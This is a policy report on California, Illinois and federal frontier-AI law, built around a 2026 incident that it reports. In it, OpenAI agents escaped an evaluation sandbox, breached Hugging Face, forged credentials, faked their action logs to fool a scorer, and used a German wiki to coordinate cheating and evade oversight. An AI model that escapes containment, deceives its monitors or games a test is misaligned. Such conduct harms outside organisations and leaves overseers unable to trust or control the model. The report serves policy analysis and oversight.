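OpenAI supported two very different bills in Illinois that spring. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February, according to PPC Land. It would have protected the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The protection extended to harm from biological or nuclear weapons and from crimes a model committed on its own. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and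 had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so one that was merely careless would still have been protected.

A developer could also meet the bill's publication requirements by agreeing to follow the rules adopted under the EU's AI Act, or by making an agreement with a federal agency that gave the government access to the model for research and evaluation. *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*, a hostile article in the right-wing magazine The New American, describes these clauses. They closely resemble the two routes Lehane had proposed to Newsom in August 2025, but the bill offered a much larger reward in the form of protection from lawsuits over mass deaths.

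OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported approaches like SB 3444 because they focused on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Fortune (2026) reported on 17 April. "All" was an exaggeration, because the bill would not have shielded intentional or reckless conduct, but it would still have removed much of the legal pressure on developers to be careful.

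About four weeks later, OpenAI endorsed SB 315. The bill combined California's and New York's transparency and reporting rules with a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Illinois lawmakers passed it overwhelmingly in late May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* credits the bill's progress partly to the "sudden change of heart" of "a key voice in the debate", very probably OpenAI.

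This endorsement is the best evidence that OpenAI's position moved before the incident. Both SB 53 and RAISE had lost their audit requirements, and in February Wiener had suggested that audits might return to California under its next governor. Calvin told Politico he had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to copy the two existing laws. He called the company's earlier state lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard" but said Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset". Calvin had little reason to flatter OpenAI, since he had fought it over two California bills and received one of its subpoenas.

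The audits check only whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, and the company still decides what the framework promises. However, an auditor could have ruled on a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about whether OpenAI had followed its own plan.

### Reverse federalism

In his May interview with Politico, Lehane called OpenAI's state strategy reverse federalism. Under this approach, large states pass laws that "mirror each other" until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. He said California, New York and Illinois would regulate anyway, so the only question was what kind of rules they would choose. His model was data privacy, where the tech industry had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because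 they prevented people from suing. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, but the three frontier AI laws also leave enforcement entirely to state attorneys general.

On 2 June, OpenAI set out the federal half of its reverse federalism plan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress use SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as "the foundation" for a national law and build beyond them. Large developers would face annual audits, and the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and a company could go ahead without penalty if the agency missed its deadline. Once this law was in place, Congress should preempt state laws on the same risks, which would include the state laws it was built on.

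The blueprint also opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's support for SB 3444 less than two months earlier, unless the bill's conditional liability shield does not count as "blanket".

Trump signed another executive order the same day, asking AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for a 30-day government review before release. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", according to SiliconANGLE. The next day, Altman took the blueprint to Congress. Semafor reported that the chances of Congress passing any AI bill that year were shrinking.

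The fullest public statement of reverse federalism came on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), Lehane listed three elements that every state should share:

- a documented safety framework, with published risk assessments for frontier models;
- reporting of serious safety incidents;
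- independent audits.

Lehane praised California for establishing the disclosure rules, New York for showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois for adding independent verification. Only Illinois required audits, though he wrote as if all three states had aligned on these measures. California would have had to strengthen SB 53 to match Illinois, but he did not ask it to.

He also warned states against adding provisions beyond the essentials. He said this risked "policy creep", a patchwork of laws that would be hard to enforce and would divert money from safety, especially at small companies. He used "mission creep" for states taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews that federal experts could handle better. OpenAI could use these warnings against a stronger bill as well as a badly drafted one, because it was deciding which elements were essential.

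Much of the reasoning came from the August 2025 letter, even though the request had changed:

| Subject | August 2025 letter | July 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| State safety rules | A company could comply by signing the EU code or a federal agreement | States should pass matching laws of their own |
| Independent audits | Not mentioned | Essential |
| Incident reporting | Not mentioned | Essential |
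| The EU code | A substitute for California's rules | Not mentioned; calls for a US-led global framework |
| National security testing | Better done by federal bodies | Better done by federal bodies |
| Small developers | Exempt them | Avoid a patchwork that burdens them |

The biggest change was that OpenAI no longer asked states to accept another government's framework in place of their own. It still preferred federal control. Lehane called a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the same proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

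OpenAI had also shown little interest in making companies report incidents that happen before a model's release. Its June blueprint proposed reporting for incidents "involving deployed models", which is narrower than SB 53, a law that already covers incidents during a company's internal use of a model. The blueprint did suggest that outside assessors examine "highly capable internal deployments", so OpenAI was aware of the risk, but it did not propose that companies report incidents in those deployments. The models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to KQED.

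## Why did the law not cover the Hugging Face incident?

The incident fell outside SB 53's reporting rule mainly because it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI was subject to the law. In January 2026 it was the only publicly known large frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The rule also applies to models that a company uses only internally, so it did not matter that one of the models was unreleased. However, there is a reasonable argument that the incident was reportable under the category for models that deceive their developer, which does not require injury.

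### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, working through many steps on their own, in a "sandbox" that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. They exploited flaws in a software service inside the sandbox to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers.

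The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which also describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the forbidden access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing the software service during an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
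| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator control of the service, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity in its own research systems. |
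| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

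The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private data belonging to Hugging Face users. In an update to its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

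Press accounts differ on some of these facts. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* dates the breakout to late July, but it began about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed it then. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that three models attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report lists two. A third internal model took part in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which may explain the higher number. OpenAI caused some of the confusion by first calling the unreleased model "pre-release", then saying a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release.

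KQED also described more than 17,000 automated actions "in a matter of hours". Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, though the agents went from their first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face added a detailed timeline to its account on 27 July and later corrected the stated length of the campaign.

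### Testing the facts against the statute

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident, and a developer has to report an event that fits any one of them.

**Theft of or tampering with model weights** counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Neither company reported an injury, so this category does not apply, regardless of what the agents took. OpenAI's summary of what the agents took from Hugging Face lists credentials, data and source code, but not the weights of a frontier model.

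**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct closely fits the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But no injuries were reported, so the incident could qualify only by meeting the $1 billion threshold for property damage. The act counts intangible property, so stolen code and data could count toward that total, but nobody has suggested a loss close to that size.

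The act does not define "loss of control", but most people would apply the term to agents that leave their sandbox and attack another company. The incident still does not qualify because the act covers only loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Under this wording, a developer would not have to report a model that escaped and did hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

The **deception of the developer** category has no injury requirement. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

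In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each part of the deception test and concluded that it was unclear whether the law applied. They wrote in July, when the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Wijk and colleagues found in August that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, which they wrongly assumed would check how they had solved their tasks. The case for deception is now stronger than it looked in July, because a developer relies on accurate transcripts to know what its models have done, and because the agents also forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's access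 controls. OpenAI could still argue that cheating on a test isn't the same as subverting its monitoring.

The law's exception for evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. It would not have applied if the agents had injured someone during a test. The exception is therefore narrower than some reports suggested, including KQED's, which said the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking against assigned targets, not whether agents would falsify records or attack an outside company. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exception for a similar reason. OpenAI's best reply would be that a test of how well models defeat security controls, run with safeguards off, encourages attempts to defeat OpenAI's controls too.

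The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argued that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries was a long way from mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. They also pointed out that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so such an increase can't be enough to meet the requirement. However, OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that capabilities seen in tests applied in real-world settings, which is at least some evidence of increased risk. The statute does not specify how large an increase is "material" or what to measure it against.

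An official could reasonably have decided either way, but the developer has to decide first, and it has an obvious reason to choose the reading that doesn't require a report. A deeper problem with the test, which Arnold and Llerena identified, is that working out whether an incident shows deception or increased risk often takes an investigation, while a report is meant to give the state the information it needs to start one.

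Even if the law had required a report, the state would have learned little from it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the report would have been due by 4 August. It would have contained only a short description and a few basic facts, and been exempt from public records requests. OpenAI gave more detail in a public post on 21 July, two weeks before that deadline.

### Would the July 2025 version have covered it?

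The July text would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident. It did not require deception to demonstrate an increased catastrophic risk, so reporting would have depended only on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the evaluation was designed to make them do so. The evidence suggests that the agents did deceive OpenAI and that the evaluation was not designed to cause this.

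The incident might also have counted as loss of control under the July version, which covered property damage as well as death and injury. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, and the agents copied private code and data. Whether that amounts to property damage is debatable, but the July version did not require the damage to reach $1 billion.

The incident would still not have qualified under the July version's other two categories. That version made any theft of model weights reportable, but there is no sign that the agents stole a frontier model's weights. Its threshold for harm to people was more than 100, compared with more than 50 in the final law, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The later amendments therefore did not weaken every part of the definition.

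Even under a broader definition, a report might not have come in time to warn anyone. With a 15-day deadline, a report on what OpenAI found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A report on the June alert would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Only a report on the activity that an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May would have been due well before the attack, by about 10 June, and only if OpenAI had recognized that activity as a critical safety incident.

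### The hearing of 10 August

California lawmakers discussed the incident at a joint hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee and its Select Committee on Cybersecurity, which Jacqui Irwin chaired, according to the agenda for *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). They scheduled the two-hour hearing to cover AI and cybersecurity in general, not to investigate OpenAI specifically.

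Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Pho (2026) reported the remark in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings about falsified records, so he could not have taken them into account.

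The committee's background paper for the hearing described the law as requiring reports of incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. That summary leaves out the deception category, the only one under which OpenAI might have had to report. The omission suggests that lawmakers may not have seen the strongest argument that the law covered the incident, but it doesn't show that Cal OES also overlooked the category.

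Bauer-Kahan's criticism went beyond this incident. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said. She also called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local understood her to mean the level of threat that requires a report. She could also have meant the computing threshold that determines which companies the law covers. That reading is plausible because the Institute for Law & AI could publicly identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, four months after the signing.

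Her doubt reveals a weakness in the law, though it is not evidence that any particular company broke it. Incident reports and assessments of internal risk go to Cal OES confidentially, and the office's first yearly summary was not due until January 2027. If companies file nothing, an outsider can't easily tell whether they had nothing to report or ignored the requirement.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A rule that covered every stolen password would be useless, but in this case the models themselves carried out the attack. The legislature's findings in SB 53 list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" and "loss of control" among its concerns. They also say that reporting should help the government respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. The Hugging Face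 incident fits that purpose much better than it fits the law's definitions.

Other authorities did hear about the attack. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also invites the public to submit incident reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one.

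### What the outside investigators could examine

Without a mandatory report, the public depended on what OpenAI chose to release and whom it let in. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR accepted no payment for the work but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

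This was enough to correct part of OpenAI's first account. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The researchers could not examine:

- the earlier incidents in training, including those in May;
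- the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July;
- how OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of its security failures. As a result, almost all the information about what OpenAI knew before the attack and why it let the tests continue comes from OpenAI. Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought the researchers had done a good job but said their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

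OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. A state investigator with legal powers would not need a company's invitation.

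Voluntary disclosure also missed at least one case. According to Mission Local, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI was tied to a May incident, not previously public, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Bonta's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did have such powers and could use them without a report to Cal OES. In August he announced a formal investigation into the incident, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry was complying with California law.

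In mid-November, Bonta sued OpenAI. He accused it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) from the California Attorney General's Office. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blamed the lack of safeguards for the Hugging Face attack. He also called OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). In law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of the community.

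Neither accusation depends on whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Other parts of SB 53 could also matter, because a company can break its own safety framework or make misleading statements about catastrophic risk without having a reportable incident.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but did not consider the work finished. By September he was arguing that Newsom should have signed its predecessor, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

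The text of SB 1047 largely supports him on reporting. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about an "artificial intelligence safety incident", defined as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and the Hugging Face incident appears to fit both. The bill did not require injury or proof of deception. OpenAI could still have argued that the incident did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. SB 53's deception category creates much the same difficulty.

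It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated. OpenAI could have argued that the ban didn't apply, and the state could have replied that an evaluation with such weak containment wasn't reasonable. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down, but this would have helped only if someone had decided to do so. When OpenAI's staff saw the agents misusing the software service on 27 June, they advised that the test could continue.

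SB 1047's yearly audits are a better reason to think the bill might have helped. They would have begun in January 2026, and an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI was following its own safety protocol, although nobody can know whether the audit would have found the weaknesses the agents used. Calvin argued that the bill would have started the work on audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have advanced state AI policy by about two years.

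Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI and called for an AI safety institute with power over reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

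Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected the criticism, saying the question left out his decision to sign SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review is limited to which models and developers the law covers, and OpenAI was already covered.

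## What did OpenAI ask California to change in August 2026?

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor their frontier models during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. In September, it added that developers should have to notify any organization their models break into. These duties would have covered the Hugging Face attack even though it injured nobody, but they would not have required OpenAI to tell the state or the public about it.

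### The timing

OpenAI's global affairs team made the request in a LinkedIn post in the final days of California's legislative session. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, and cited a Politico report that it might be too late to pass them that year.

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called on governments to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. A week later, Cal OES told lawmakers that the July attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. In its post eleven days after that, OpenAI emphasized monitoring rather than disclosure.

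OpenAI had also slowed some of its own work by then. Earlier in August, it said that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Separately, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI made its request, but smaller runs, other research and customer products continued.

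### What OpenAI asked for

In the post, OpenAI said it supported SB 53 as an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" and wanted to work with the legislature and the governor to strengthen it. It also cited recent incidents as a reason to keep the law's protections up to date. According to a Korean news report, *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (김, 2026), the stated aim is a framework in which developers find problems early, respond quickly and share ways of making the industry safer.

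The first proposed duty was "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. SB 53 contains no such duty and lets each company decide how much monitoring to promise in its framework. OpenAI's proposal would require every covered company to follow a specific safety practice, a kind of requirement that SB 53 mostly avoids.

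That wording does not specify how much of a model's activity a company would have to check, how quickly, or what it would have to do if it found a problem. The last omission matters most, because OpenAI's staff had noticed misbehaving agents in June and let the test continue, and a duty to monitor would not have changed that decision unless it came with a duty to act.

The definition of "frontier model" could also be a problem, because the California Legislature limited it to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under a literal reading, a model still in training doesn't count until it passes that number, so the monitoring duty could start late in training unless lawmakers also changed the definition. This would probably matter little for incidents like July's, because companies usually teach models to work as agents after the initial training run, which uses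 much of the computing.

OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Unlike SB 53, this definition would cover a break-in at one company without mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The word "could" also extends the definition to behavior before a theft, such as agents searching for another company's passwords.

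But the definition is narrow in other ways. The victim has to be outside the developer, and the conduct has to threaten both the victim's security controls and its confidential information. An agent that broke into a company and deleted public files, or shut down a service without reading anything private, might not count.

OpenAI asked for stronger cybersecurity safeguards "specifically to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls". SB 53 already makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, but this request concerned security breaches by the models themselves. Of all the proposals, it comes closest to addressing the cause of the July attack, because the agents escaped through a flawed service inside OpenAI's own systems. However, a requirement for "strengthening" protections is hard to enforce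 without a standard to measure them against.

OpenAI gave a fuller version of the proposal on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that companies should have to give affected parties "prompt written notice" if a model under development or evaluation circumvents another organization's security controls without authorization and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys that organization's protected systems or confidential information. According to Lehane, OpenAI had already "advocated in California" for this requirement.

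The September wording is broader than the August wording because it covers access to a protected system even if the model never reaches anything confidential. It also covers alteration and destruction. But it applies only if the model actually got in, whereas the August definition included conduct that only *could* lead to a break-in. That difference makes sense, since a company should look for warning signs but can only notify a victim once there is one. Lehane did not define "materially" or "prompt", so a developer would have some room to decide that a break-in was too minor to mention.

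A notice requirement would have added little in July, because Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it identified its own agents as the attackers. The requirement would be more useful to a victim that had not noticed a break-in.

| Matter | What SB 53 already required | What OpenAI proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in training and testing | No set duty; large developers publish how they manage risks from internal use | Mandatory monitoring for potential serious incidents |
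| Definition of a serious incident | Four categories, most of which require death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage | Bypassing a third party's security controls and compromising its confidential information |
| Cybersecurity | Large developers publish how they protect unreleased model weights | Stronger protections throughout development, to stop models getting around internal controls |
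| Notice to victims | None | Prompt written notice (September wording) |
| Reports to the state | Within 15 days for a critical safety incident | No wider duty |
| Independent audits | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | No increase |

### What the request left out

The most surprising omission is independent audits. Five weeks earlier, Lehane had listed them among the elements that every state's law should share, and California's law still lacked them. OpenAI may have thought a smaller amendment had a better chance so late in the session, but it didn't say so. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require technical assessments, because the government could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive material. That argument concerns who should test models for danger, and it is a weaker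 reason for California not to require audits of whether a company follows its own published framework. Illinois was already going to require those audits.

OpenAI did not ask for higher penalties either. The new duties might not even carry a fine under the existing penalty clause, which covers only the violations it lists. Failing to monitor models or notify a victim is not clearly among them, so lawmakers would have had to add the new duties to the list to ensure they carried a fine.

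The proposal also would not have given Cal OES any more information about what AI companies were doing. A developer would monitor its own models and, under the September wording, write to the organization it had harmed. The victim could then go to the authorities or the press, but it might prefer to keep a security failure quiet. Lehane did support federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents, and said OpenAI was still working out which incidents those requirements should cover.

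The definition also excludes harm inside the developer's own systems. Five days after the request, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An attack that stays inside the company can still be an important warning, as the compromise of a shared service in early July was.

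The proposal partly addresses this danger. Its cybersecurity clause is about internal controls, and agents that take over an internal service and reach the internet are arguably doing something that "could" lead to an attack on someone else. A company would therefore have had a reason to watch for such behavior, but no duty to tell anyone about it.

### Which incidents would the definition cover?

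The Hugging Face attack fits both versions easily, since the agents got past the company's security and copied private data.

The incident on the German website is much harder to fit. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a site for programmers, starting in May (Seetharaman and Satter, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). They used it to exchange advice on cheating at tasks, bypassing OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their behavior. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups elsewhere on the site. The agents added roughly 17,000 posts to a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

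Anyone could edit DseWiki, so the agents did not have to bypass security controls to post there, and a public message board holds little confidential information. Evading a moderator's deletions is misconduct, but it is not obviously a security breach. The best argument that the incident would be covered is that the agents also tried to tamper with the website itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this was attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. If Olejnik was right and the attempt also threatened confidential information, it might count under the August wording. Under the September wording, it would trigger a notice only if it succeeded.

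The wiki therefore probably falls outside the proposal, even though a disclosure law would have made the most difference in a case like this. Outside researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized agents. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet. So OpenAI may already have known about the wiki when it proposed its definition on 21 August, though this doesn't show that the company chose the wording to exclude it.

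Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked the company after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*.

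OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the Reuters story. It conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", Calcalist reported. It also promised to publish a framework for reporting misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. The framework could cover the wiki but would be voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that expanding the law would be a more durable solution.

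OpenAI reported the wiki incident under European law. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. OpenAI's proposed changes to California's law would probably not have covered the incident.

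Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had reached at least 12 more websites. On one of them, an FBI site for crime statistics, the agents used other people's access keys to get around restrictions on automated visitors. The data was public, so nothing confidential was at risk and the August definition would not apply. Under the September wording, a company might have to notify the FBI if the site counted as a "protected system" and the access was material. The case is borderline because the harm was trivial but the agents used other people's credentials.

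Anthropic's incidents look more serious. The company disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken out of their testing environments and infiltrated three outside organizations, according to Engadget. Mission Local described incidents at both Anthropic and Meta as unauthorized access to the production systems that run outside organizations' services. If that is accurate, the September wording would probably require both companies to notify those organizations, as long as the access was material and the models were large enough for SB 53 to cover.

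The August wording is less certain to apply to either company. Entering a production system usually means bypassing a security control, but it doesn't always put confidential information at risk. Meta's case is more doubtful because less is known about what its models did.

### What OpenAI said it had already adopted

In his September post, Lehane listed changes that OpenAI had made to its own development process. They match the August request closely:

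- expanded monitoring of models that use tools during training and evaluation;
- stronger isolation of its most advanced research work;
- clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern.

OpenAI had gone further with Astra by monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and requiring an alignment evaluation before more of the company could use it. It did not ask California to require that evaluation or the escalation rules. Leaving out the escalation rules is notable because the decision to let the test continue in June was a failure to escalate.

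OpenAI was mostly asking the state to require measures it said it was already taking. That made the request less of a sacrifice, but it still had value because a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted OpenAI as saying that its new protections had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. A law would also bind competitors that had not adopted such safeguards.

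OpenAI could commit itself to the new monitoring and security measures without waiting for lawmakers by writing them into its published framework, which SB 53 already requires it to follow. An amendment would be more binding, because a company can revise its own framework.

Even if the law required monitoring, it might not catch misbehavior. Nolan reported that OpenAI's own tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning revealed about possible misbehavior. A company could check all of that reasoning and still miss what the model was doing. Lehane's September post partly addressed this by saying developers should also have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", but he did not say how they should prove it or who would judge the evidence.

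## Did California strengthen the law, and what did OpenAI support next?

California did not adopt the changes to SB 53 that OpenAI requested on 21 August 2026, and there is no sign that any lawmaker introduced them before the session ended ten days later. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on fuller incident reporting after he takes office in January 2027, but by early December that promise had not led to a bill. California did enact two laws, both supported by OpenAI, on outside assessors of AI systems, but neither requires a developer to use one.

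### What happened to SB 53

The best evidence that the incident rules stayed the same is that Newsom asked state agencies on 18 September for advice on updating the definition of a critical safety incident. That request would have made little sense if lawmakers had just updated the definition. In November, his advisers recommended cutting the reporting deadline from the 15 days set by the law he signed in 2025.

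It is harder to establish whether anyone tried to amend the law. *Watch Bills* (2026), Cal OES's list of bills it is following, gives the status of 67 measures up to 27 August, and none of their titles suggests a change to SB 53. The nearest match is SB 1159, "Artificial intelligence: transparency and governance". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), that bill as first written made clear that AI systems do not count as people under laws on matters such as public records and open meetings.

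The list is incomplete, since it also leaves out both assessor bills that became law and stops four days before the session ended. However, California's constitution normally requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the vote, so lawmakers would have had to publish any amendment by 28 August, about a week after OpenAI's post.

### The two laws on outside assessors

The legislature approved state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 on the last day of the session. McNerney said it was time for California to take the lead in assessing AI's safety risks because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). The other bill, AB 1405, was Bauer-Kahan's.

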